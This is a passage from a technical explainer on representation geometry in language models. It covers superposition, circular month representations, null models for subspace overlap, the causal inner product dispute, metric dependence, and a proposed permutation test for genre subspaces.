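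(1 − |wᵢ|²)zᵢ

so it is proportional to the value that the network is trying to restore.

Suppose 12 month features rise and fall smoothly through the year. When one month is at its peak value of 1, a month k steps away has the value cos(30°·k), measured from its average. All the variation comes from a cosine wave and a sine wave, so two dimensions are enough. The best linear autoencoder spaces the 12 vectors evenly around a circle and gives each a squared length of 1/6. When December is at its peak, its own signal contributes 1/6 of its reconstructed value and the other 11 months contribute 5/6. The autoencoder reconstructs every value exactly, even though the vectors for neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87 and are far from orthogonal.

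Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a linear readout can recover the features despite their overlap. Some error remains because the covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of that error, so constructive interference and filtering can operate in the same network.

The two arrangements also need weights of different sizes. In the month example, the squared lengths of the vectors add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and the same holds for any projection of this kind. If the network instead relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each stored feature needs a vector of length about 1, so the total is roughly the number of features, or 12 for the months. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total would be 200 with the projection and about 10,000 with the ReLU if every word were stored. Weight decay, a training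 penalty on the squared size of the weights, therefore favours the projection, especially when there are far more features than dimensions.

### From circles to opposite pairs

Prieto and colleagues first tested these ideas on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle like the months. For each sample, they picked a point in the year and switched each month on or off at random, with months near that point more likely to be on. An autoencoder without a ReLU learned the circular pattern of the covariance. With a ReLU, the autoencoder learned the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and formed antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. At 12, each feature had its own dimension and the overlaps disappeared.

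Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit as antipodal pairs. Months half a year apart are also the least likely to be active together, so giving them opposite directions causes the least interference. The same data can therefore produce either arrangement, depending on how many dimensions are available.

On Wikipedia text, the 200-dimensional network grouped related words together, with clusters for verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back, which fits the weight-size argument. The evidence comes from two-dimensional maps drawn with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together, and two other mapping methods showed similar clusters. These maps show that related words have neighbouring vectors, but they don't preserve angles, so they can't be used to measure how far the cosines are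 from chance.

Comparing how well the network restores a word alone and in context gives more direct evidence. If interference only did harm, the network would restore a word best when no other word was present. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, it restored almost nothing from the word alone but explained more than half of the variance on real blocks. Context improved the restored value in 81% of the validation blocks that contained "Beatles" and 81% of those that contained "Christmas", which the network restored at only 0.2 instead of 1 when it appeared alone. The ReLU and the bias mostly prevented false readings in blocks with similar context but without the word. The tradeoff is that the network restores a word more weakly when it appears in an unusual context, which is the problem with "Christmas in July" that Vompa described.

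Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words a linear readout could recover from an 800-dimensional network. They classed the 522 most frequent words as in linear superposition and another 4,073 as needing a non-linear readout. The count of 522 is weak evidence for constructive interference, because their definition requires only that a word's vector is not exactly orthogonal to all the others and that a linear readout recovers the word well enough. In 800 dimensions, 522 words could meet both conditions with nearly orthogonal vectors.

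Words that the network restored poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, still formed clusters by meaning, so a meaningful position does not show that the network represents a word well. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network places these words using patterns they share with others, before it has enough room to distinguish them. A language model could likewise place a feature among others of its genre while storing little about that feature.

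### The circle of months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported circular arrangements of months and days in language models and revised the superposition hypothesis to fit them. The revised hypothesis requires near-orthogonality only between independent groups of features, so the directions for different months may overlap.

Prieto and colleagues found the circle of months in the text itself, before training any network. In WikiText-103, January occurs more often with February and December than with August. The first two principal components of the months' 12 columns of zeros and ones formed a circle, as did the vectors learned by a 1,000-dimensional ReLU autoencoder. Seasonal words were aligned with their months, so "December" raised the readout of "Christmas", while the contributions of all 12 months together nearly cancelled. As the layer became wider,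 the months lost their circular arrangement and approached right angles to one another. Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered arrangement at greater widths.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why the circle appears. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each month is, depends only on the time between them. The derivation then takes three steps:

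1. Write the co-occurrence strengths in a 12-by-12 table. Each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.
2. The principal components of such a table are always waves around the year, in pairs of a sine and a cosine with the same frequency.
3. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between months, the slowest pair, with one cycle per year, has the largest amplitude. Plotting the months on those two components gives a circle, and the faster waves add ripples.

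The theory applies directly to word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues found that the theory's predictions matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

They then removed every sentence in which two months occurred together and retrained the embeddings. With a moderate number of dimensions, the months still formed a circle. They explain this by the time of year affecting the frequency of many other words, which still connect the months. Two features can therefore have related directions because they occur with the same other features, even if they are never active together. This complicates the argument from mutual exclusiveness, which considers only whether the two features themselves co-occur. If genre works like season, two features of news reports could be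 aligned even if no single report contains both.

A circle can also arise without any correlation in the data. Networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, place the numbers on circles because they use sines and cosines to add them. Similarly, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. No cities were correlated in its training data, but its city vectors contained a map, from which a linear probe predicted the coordinates of unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the map's two directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those two lowered it to 22%. A circle of months in a language model could therefore reflect the statistics of text, a calculation with dates, or both.

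### Two predictions for genre

The co-occurrence argument and constructive interference make opposite predictions about features that are active on the same text and, at least in an idealised case, about genre subspaces. If news features never occur in stories and story features never occur in news reports, the table of co-occurrences splits into a news block and a story block, with zeros everywhere else. Unless two components are equally strong, each principal component of the table (computed without subtracting averages) lies within one block. A linear projection therefore gives each genre its own dimensions, perpendicular to the other's.

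| | Co-occurrence argument | Constructive interference |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on the same text | Nearly at right angles | Aligned if they are correlated |
| Features specific to different genres | Free to share dimensions | In separate dimensions |
| Conditions that favour it | Wide layer, weak or no weight decay, weak correlations | Narrow layer, weight decay, covariance close to low rank |

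None of these experiments used genre labels, so the genre predictions are extrapolations. Real news reports and stories also share most of their vocabulary and grammar, and neither prediction covers the features they have in common.

The experiments conflict less than the two accounts do. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features moved side by side and then merged as room ran out. Prieto and colleagues found that overlaps shrank when there was plenty of room. The accounts disagree mainly about which conditions resemble those in a language model.

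Language models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, and developers commonly train them with weight decay. Both conditions favour alignment. But the bag-of-words task may exaggerate the benefits of alignment, because the network must restore every word in 20 records. Prieto and colleagues found that longer blocks made the covariance closer to low rank and the learned solution more linear. They also saw semantic clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list all the words seen so far, a task closer to bag-of-words than to predicting the next word. Their autoencoders also used the same vector for reading and writing, which a language model need not do. They acknowledge having no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

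Strong enough correlations between inputs do seem to determine how features are arranged. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between features in small classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the patterns of cosines in different networks had a correlation of only about 0.17. When all the inputs were correlated, it was between 0.80 and 0.92. Training a language model several times could provide a similar check. If the same pairs of features overlap every time, chance packing is an unlikely explanation.

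### How to tell them apart in a language model

The most direct comparison would measure two quantities for many pairs of features: the cosine between their directions and how often they are active together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses a suitable measure of co-activation for two features with values zᵢ and zⱼ:

average of zᵢzⱼ / √(average of zᵢ² × average of zⱼ²)

For features that are never negative, co-activation is 0 if they are never active together and 1 if their values are always proportional. The same paper proves that neither the cosine nor the co-activation of two SAE features constrains the other, even if the autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly, so researchers have to measure both.

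If the co-occurrence argument is right, features that are often active together should have cosines near zero, and large overlaps should occur between features that are rarely active together. If constructive interference dominates, cosines should rise with co-activation. The comparison should use pairs of similar frequency, because frequent features are active together more often by chance, and Guo and colleagues found that frequent features also receive more room.

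*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found an average cosine of about 0.29 between SAE decoder vectors active on the same token, with a distinct peak at 0. Random directions in GPT-2's activation space, which has at least 768 dimensions, would have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of at most 0.036. The measured cosines suggest that some pairs are aligned and others are nearly orthogonal. However, an SAE tends to select features that point partly towards the activation it is describing, which makes their cosines with one another more likely to be positive. Without the cosines of similar pairs that are not active together, we can't tell from the 0.29 average whether co-occurrence caused the alignment.

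Testing whether the overlap helps the model requires a version of the "Beatles" test, because cosines could rise clearly with co-activation even if the overlap did not help. A researcher could take an activation in which a feature is present, subtract the contributions of the features that usually accompany it, and measure the feature again along the direction that later layers read. The measurement should become weaker and less accurate if the interference is constructive, but stay the same or improve if the other features contribute only noise.

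## Tests that separate structure from chance

The average cosine of 0.29 between SAE features on the same token is hard to interpret without a comparison, as is any other measurement of angles or subspaces. A null model provides that comparison by specifying what we would measure if the claimed structure were absent. The choice of null model can reverse a conclusion, and a dispute about orthogonal concepts in language models depends largely on that choice.

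### Measuring how much two subspaces overlap

The columns of a matrix A are k₁ perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B are k₂ perpendicular unit vectors that span the other. The matrix AᵀB contains the dot product of every column of A with every column of B. Its singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal axes) are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces.

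For example, suppose the columns of A are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the columns of B are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then AᵀB has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 53°. Choosing different orthonormal bases for the same two planes can change the entries of AᵀB but not its singular values.

The mean squared cosine sums up the overlap in one number, here (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. If a cloud of points varies equally in every direction of plane B, projecting it onto plane A keeps 68% of its variance.

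We can calculate the chance value from the entries of AᵀB, because the squared singular values of a matrix have the same sum as its squared entries. If B is random, each entry is the dot product of two unit vectors, one of them random, and its square averages 1/d. There are k₁k₂ entries, so the sum averages k₁k₂/d, which we can think of as the number of dimensions the two subspaces share. Two random rank-4 subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space share on average 16/5,120, or about 0.003, of a dimension. Dividing by 4 gives a mean squared cosine of about 0.0008, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003.

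Larger subspaces overlap much more. In 5,120 dimensions, the smallest angle between two random subspaces is about 74° if each has 100 dimensions and about 54° if each has 500. Reporting only the smallest angle can therefore make unrelated subspaces look related.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) compared subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions. The model answered questions such as which month comes six months after August, and similar ones about weekdays, hours and plain sums. For each task, they trained a subspace of at most 16 dimensions so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the answer in a predicted way. The overlap between different tasks' subspaces for the same quantity peaked at similar layers. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces would have a mean squared cosine of 0.004 at every layer, so chance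 alone would not produce this peak.

### Six null models

Random subspaces match the real ones only in their number of dimensions. Other null models preserve more properties of the real data, so a result that differs from theirs rules out more alternative explanations.

| Null model | What it preserves | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The number of dimensions | Any high-dimensional space gives this result |
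| Synthetic data with the same covariance | How much activations vary in each direction | Uneven variance alone gives this result |
| Shuffled labels | All the activations | Any division of these documents gives this result |
| Random sets of concepts | The model and the fitting procedure | The procedure gives this result for any list of words |
| Network with random weights | The architecture and the texts | The words and the architecture give this result without training |
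| Two halves of one genre | The genre and the amount of text | Fitting to a limited sample gives this result |

To test for a difference between two genres with synthetic data, a researcher should generate both synthetic genres from the covariance of the two real genres combined. If the researcher instead uses each genre's own covariance, the null model already contains the difference being tested.

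*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses several null models together. The paper examines large tables of a model's predictions, with one row for each opening passage and columns for possible continuations. A few hundred patterns reproduced each table fairly well. Random tables of the same size lack this property, so table size doesn't explain it. In OLMo-1b, an open model with published training snapshots, the property was absent at the start of training and appeared early on, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it either.

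Comparing two halves of one genre shows how much overlap to expect when there is no real difference. Suppose the subspaces for news and stories have a mean squared cosine of 0.6, which is hundreds of times the chance value for random subspaces. If two halves of the news reports reach 0.95, the genres still differ considerably. If the halves reach only 0.62, most of the apparent difference comes from having too little text.

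### Why uniform random directions are too weak

Activations are usually anisotropic: they vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) found variances ranging from about 0.015 to 36.6 even in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Uniform random sampling doesn't account for this unevenness, so it is as likely to pick a direction that the network barely uses as any other.

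The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the data effectively use. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. If all d variances are equal, the ratio is d. Suppose the ratio is 50 for activations in 5,120 dimensions. Two random vectors from a Gaussian with that covariance will typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14, which is ten times the value for uniform random directions. A typical cosine of 0.1 between features would then be large compared with uniform random directions, but smaller than the 0.14 expected from the uneven variances alone.

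The problem is worse for fitted subspaces. If one direction accounts for half the variance in every genre, principal component analysis will include it in every genre's subspace. Two rank-4 subspaces that share this direction have a mean squared cosine of at least 0.25, more than 300 times the chance value of 0.0008. We can't use this overlap to judge whether news and stories differ, because two sets of news reports would also share the direction.

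### Why to shuffle documents

A permutation test checks whether genre labels matter by reassigning them at random many times and counting how often the shuffled labels give a difference as large as the real ones. It works only if the shuffled units would be interchangeable when genre makes no difference. Tokens don't meet this condition because those from the same document share a topic, an author and much of their vocabulary.

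If we shuffle the labels token by token, each pretend genre gets tokens from every document, so the two pretend genres have nearly identical subspaces. The test therefore compares the real difference with a baseline near zero. The real genres contain different documents, and their subspaces will differ for that reason alone. Groups of documents sorted by the first letter of their titles could pass the same test.

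Counting tokens also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Suppose we have 40 documents of 500 tokens each, and the correlation between two tokens' values in the same document is 0.1. An average over these 20,000 tokens is only as precise as an average over about 390 independent ones.

Shuffling whole documents solves this if there are enough of them. With three documents per genre, there are ten ways to divide the six documents into two equal groups, so the p-value (the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one) cannot fall below 0.1. If all the news comes from a few newspapers, house style may also make articles from the same newspaper alike, so the researcher should keep each newspaper's articles together when shuffling.

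### The causal inner product

The dispute about orthogonal concepts concerns the last step of a language model. The model stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to e raised to the dot product of γ(y) and the model's final activation λ.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Changing male to female turns "king" into "queen", and changing English to French turns "king" into "roi". The paper calls these two concepts causally separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word can't be changed into both languages at once.

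Training on predictions does not determine the angles between the unembedding vectors γ(y), so testing whether separable concepts have orthogonal directions requires choosing an inner product, the rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. If we multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix M and every λ by the transpose of M's inverse, the dot products between the λ and the γ(y) stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the angles between the γ(y) can change.

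Park and colleagues chose theirs by requiring causally separable concepts to be orthogonal, and named the result a causal inner product. To find one, they assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a randomly chosen word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves d numbers free, and they had no principle for choosing them. The simplest choice gives

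inner product of γ and γ′ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using this rule is the same as whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Among 27 concepts tested in Llama 2 7B, most pairs were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. The larger overlaps occurred within groups of related concepts, such as those about verbs or pairs of languages. Adding the male-to-female direction to the final activation after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king".

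### Hierarchies and polytopes

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They reasoned that making an animal word more likely should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. From this requirement, they proved that if suitable vectors exist, then

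- the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "mammal"
- the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal"

Under the theorem, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part, so the two vectors are not orthogonal to each other. The vectors for a set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish are then the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

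"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested its theory mainly on Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of meanings. The test used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words each in the model's vocabulary. For each category, the paper estimated a direction along which the category's words have nearly the same value, well away from the value for other words. The geometry approximately matched the theory.

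### Feelings and nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and a later, longer reply tested whether the same geometry would appear where it should not. For the first reply, the critics ran the original code on two new word lists. One sorted emotion words into categories such as joy, sadness and anger, and the other used nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Words for joy lay near zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values. The nonsense categories gave the same kinds of plot as the animals and also formed polytopes.

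The longer reply, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, added a network with random weights. After whitening, even an untrained table of unembedding vectors produced the orthogonal relations and the polytopes. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Whitening pushes the vocabulary vectors as far towards mutual orthogonality as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all orthogonal.
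2. With orthogonal tokens, the theorem's relations hold for any nested categories, including invented ones.
3. Gemma 2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all orthogonal. But random vectors in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.022, so the relations should still hold approximately.
4. Near-orthogonality is therefore what we should expect by default. To count as evidence, the cosines would have to be clearly smaller than 0.022.

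Golechha and colleagues illustrate step 2 with six tokens and made-up categories. Let a "blegg" be any of the tokens a, b and c, and let a "lant" be token a alone. If each token has its own axis, the vector for a category is the average of its tokens' vectors:

- blegg: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)
- lant: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. The vector for "blegg" is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two, just as the theorem requires for "animal" and "mammal". No property of language or training entered the calculation. (Subtracting the average vector, as whitening does, leaves the six tokens with cosines of −0.2 rather than 0, but the relation still holds exactly.)

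After whitening, the average squared cosine between vocabulary vectors, weighted by their squared lengths, is almost exactly 1/2,048 in Gemma 2B, whatever the model learned. Random directions give the same value, which is close to the lowest average the Welch bound allows. Whitening fixes the average overlap in advance, so we can only discover which words overlap.

The polytopes are easier to explain. A few random points in thousands of dimensions are almost always the corners of a polytope, because it is very unlikely that one of them lies inside the shape formed by the others.

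### What survives of the dispute

The result for joy and sadness is consistent with the theory of Park and colleagues, which predicts that every word outside a category has a value of zero on that category's axis. Joy words should therefore be near zero on the sadness axis, and opposite meanings don't require opposite directions. The nonsense categories are a more serious objection, because they show that the plots would look much the same if the categories meant nothing. Even so, the replies compare plots by eye, so they show only that this evidence can't distinguish meaningful categories from random ones, not that the two have identical geometry.

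Park and colleagues (2024) ran a control that answers part of the objection. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the unseen words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words and repeated the procedure, the unseen words' average fell to about 0. Shuffling keeps the same set of vectors, so whitening and high dimension cannot explain the difference, and words in a WordNet category do share a direction in the trained model.

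That control supports the existence of category vectors, but it doesn't test their orthogonality. In a 2025 conference talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues also compared the cosines between category vectors with distances in WordNet and with the cosines from shuffled vectors. The shuffled comparison is essential because related categories share words. Even if the token vectors were orthogonal, the vectors for a random category of 200 words and a subset of 50 of them would have a cosine of 0.5. A commenter on the longer reply raised a similar problem with the main plot of animals, where mammal words help define both axes and so would land in the upper right corner whatever the model had learned.

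The groups of related concepts in Llama 2 are also more informative than the near-orthogonality of the rest, since random directions would not be grouped by meaning. But some of the grouping would occur even if the words' vectors were random. For example, the English-to-French and French-to-German directions would still overlap because both involve the vectors of French words. The change from "king" to "queen" is a change in the model's predictions, so it doesn't depend on the dispute.

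*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts, from how often words appear near one another, that the first principal components separate broad branches of WordNet and later components separate finer ones. This pattern appeared in both word embeddings and language models. The paper calls the hierarchical geometry "real and robust", but finds that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

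This evidence is of limited use for studying genre. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can't place Babe Ruth among the baseball players. Genre raises the same problem, because no single token turns a news report into a short story.

### The same trap with two genres

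Whitening can make genre subspaces appear where none exist. Suppose a researcher combines equal amounts of news and stories, subtracts each genre's average, and whitens the result so that the combined data has a variance of 1 in every direction. The variances of the news and the stories then add up to 2 in each direction, so if the news has a variance of 1.3, the stories must have 0.7.

After whitening on both genres together, the four directions in which the news varies most are the four in which the stories vary least. If we fit a rank-4 subspace to each genre, all the principal angles will therefore be 90°. These angles are not evidence that the genres are separate, because two random halves of the news reports would give the same result. The variances of the two halves along a direction might be 1.02 and 0.98 instead of 1.3 and 0.7, but the ranking of directions would still be reversed.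 Comparing two halves of one genre reveals this error. So does fitting the whitening and the subspaces on one set of documents and measuring variance on another, because differences that are only noise will not recur.

### Angles depend on the metric

The freedom that Park and colleagues found at a model's last step also exists elsewhere in neural networks. If a layer computes Wh from an activation h, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, without changing the result. This replacement can change the angles between activations and between feature directions.

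For example, suppose a model writes two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reads them along the same vectors. If D leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), the write vectors become those of "cat" and "happy", 45° apart, and the compensated read vectors also match that earlier example. The orthogonal pair and the "cat" and "happy" pair can therefore describe the same computation.

Cain inserted such changes into small trained networks. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a network that classifies small photographs, Cain used a D that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others. Predictions again stayed the same, but about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour afterwards. Cain notes that larger transformers may restrict this freedom.

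The restriction depends on where in a transformer we measure. Most current transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. Adjusting the weights can undo a rotation exactly, but not a general D, because a general D changes the lengths of different activations by different factors. Angles in the residual stream are therefore less arbitrary than angles after the final rescaling, where the activation affects the predictions only through dot products.

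An attention head, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another, computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and uses their dot product. Many different sets of queries and keys give the same dot products. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that changing all the queries and compensating in the keys leaves the model's function intact but changes the cosines between keys. They point out that a memory-saving method that discards stored tokens according to those cosines could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

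Yao and colleagues also classify common measurements by the changes of coordinates that they survive:

- Any invertible linear change preserves the rank of a set of activations, the dimension in which two subspaces intersect, and canonical correlations (the strongest correlations between weighted sums of two sets of measurements).
- Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, principal angles, participation ratios and intrinsic dimension, but uneven stretching can change them.
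- Rotations preserve lengths, distances and an SAE's reconstruction error, but even uniform rescaling changes them.

Dot products between a model's read vectors and write vectors also stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the two kinds of vector change in compensating ways. These products determine interference, so the amount of interference does not depend on the metric, although the angles between write vectors do. The cosine between a probe's weights (a read vector) and a steering vector (a write vector) also depends on the metric, because it is the dot product divided by the two vectors' lengths, which vary with the metric.

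A suitable quantity for comparing genres is the variance of a weighted sum of an activation's entries over news, divided by the variance of the same sum over stories. The largest and smallest ratios that any choice of weights can give are the same in every coordinate system. All the ratios are 1 if the two genres vary in the same way, but some will be very large and others close to 0 if each genre has dimensions of its own.

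These ratios are difficult to estimate with little text. Yao and colleagues cite a result that a similarity measure unchanged by every invertible linear transformation can't be used to distinguish representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. This is the first step of the whitening argument, applied to texts instead of tokens. Researchers often reduce the number of dimensions first by keeping only the strongest principal components, but which components are strongest depends on the metric, so the result does too.

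Angles are still meaningful as facts about a trained model's particular weights. Weight decay also makes training favor some coordinates over others that yield the same predictions. Yao and colleagues accept such facts as legitimate, but they ask researchers to show that a pattern of angles recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

### A test for a genre subspace

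Suppose we want to know whether news reports and short stories vary along different dimensions in a model's residual stream. We could collect ten reports from each of 20 newspapers and ten stories from each of 20 magazines, with similar topics and lengths in the two genres. We then put half the newspapers and half the magazines in a fitting set and the rest in a test set. We choose the layer and the number of dimensions, say 50, using only the fitting set.

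We subtract each document's mean activation from every activation in that document. This removes any fixed offset between genres and much of the effect of each document's topic, so the test is about variation within documents. We then use principal component analysis on the fitting set to find a 50-dimensional subspace for news and another for stories.

Each test document gets a score:

score = share of its variance in the news subspace − share of its variance in the story subspace

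The test statistic is the average score of the news reports minus that of the stories. Suppose the news subspace holds 42% of the variance of the test reports and 38% of the variance of the test stories, while the story subspace holds 37% and 41%. The average scores are then 42 − 37 = 5 points for news and 38 − 41 = −3 points for stories, so the statistic is 8 points.

To build the null distribution, we keep the two subspaces fixed and shuffle the genre labels among the 20 newspapers and magazines in the test set, giving all documents from the same source the same label. A random sample of 9,999 of the 184,756 ways to assign ten labels of each kind is enough. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that give 8 points or more, divided by 10,000.

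Even with a small p-value, the effect in this example would be small. Each genre's own subspace captures about 40% of its variance, on average 4 percentage points more than the other genre's subspace does, so the two genres share most of their main dimensions. We should run the same procedure on two topics within the news, such as courts and football, with the same number of sources for each. If the topics also differ by 4 points, the difference is not specific to genre. Running the test on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the difference comes from the words alone. We could also check whether the result depends on the metric by repeating the test after whitening with the covariance of activations on unrelated text.

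If the test finds no genre subspace, we need to know how large a subspace it could have detected. To measure this, we can shuffle the genre labels across all 40 sources, which breaks any real link with genre, and then plant an artificial one. We add random amounts of ten fixed directions to every activation labelled as news, scaled so that they make up 1% of the variance, and run the whole test again. We repeat this several hundred times with fresh shuffles, at 1%, 2% and 5%, to see how often the test detects each amount. If it detects 5% in four runs out of five but 1% in only one out of ten, a negative result is good evidence against a large genre subspace but hardly any against a small one. Adding more newspapers and magazines would make a small subspace easier to detect, and would help much more than taking more tokens from the same documents.

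## Angles between feature vectors in trained models

The true feature directions in a trained language model are unknown, so researchers measure angles between vectors that might approximate them. They have used the model's token vectors, directions built from pairs of opposite words, and the decoder vectors of SAEs. Most pairs of these vectors are close to orthogonal, but vectors with related meanings overlap in patterns that chance does not explain.

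### The output vectors of tokens

A language model's output matrix holds one unembedding vector for each token. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) averaged the squared cosine between pairs of these vectors in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width (the number of dimensions, d in earlier formulas). The researchers described the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

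Random directions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m, and by the Welch bound no arrangement of so many vectors could have a much lower one. A value near 1/m therefore shows that token vectors are nearly orthogonal on average, but not that training found a special arrangement. The trend alone is even weaker evidence, because vectors confined to a third of the dimensions would average 3/m, which also falls in proportion to 1/m. The result is evidence against a large component common to all tokens. If every unit vector had a component of 0.3 along one shared direction, the average would level off at about 0.008 however wide the model became.

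An average over all pairs also obscures small groups of similar vectors. Suppose a model has 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, and each token's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the vectors of five other tokens. Those similar pairs raise the mean squared cosine by only about 10%, which would be hard to see in noisy data.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the sizes of the cosines varied from pair to pair in small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. Among the features that a network represented most strongly, the sizes usually varied less than among random vectors, so training had evened out the overlaps. The exceptions came mainly from data in which a few features were much more frequent than the rest, and those features took up more of the space. We would learn more from the same comparison on the output matrices than from the mean.

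Token vectors are also a poor substitute for the features of middle layers. The output matrix represents candidate tokens, only one of which can come next, while a middle layer has to represent many properties of a text at once. The dispute over the causal inner product also showed that a model's predictions don't fully determine the angles between its output vectors.

### Directions from pairs of opposites

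A researcher can build a direction for a chosen property by subtracting the vector for one word from the vector for its opposite. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, did this for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged them. They compared these axes with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. Across 301 words, the cosine between a word's vector and an axis correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

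In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Uneven variance in the embeddings could produce overlaps of that size, but it would not explain which axes overlap. The cosine between two axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales.

Part of that match could come from the word lists. If two lists of ten pairs share one pair, their axes have a cosine of 0.1 even when all the other differences are orthogonal. Near-synonyms would have a similar effect. Kozlowski and colleagues left out scales that were too close to others, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

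They also tried the whitening that Park and colleagues used to make unrelated concepts orthogonal. It lowered the average correlation between word positions and human ratings by about 20%. Whitening therefore removed some overlap that carried information about meaning.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the study in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They represented each of 360 words by its average activation over four prompts, such as a request to define the word, and built 32 axes from opposites as before. Correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8, and the cosines between axes again followed the human associations.

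Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people's ratings on many such scales reduce to about three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The axes in the models show a similar reduction. The first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. For orthogonal axes of equal length, they would account for 9%. But for random axes in a space with only 50 effective dimensions, they would account for about 25%, so we need the participation ratio of the activations to judge the larger model's result. The three-dimensional subspaces from the model and the survey matched closely as wholes, but only the first of the individual components, good versus bad, matched well.

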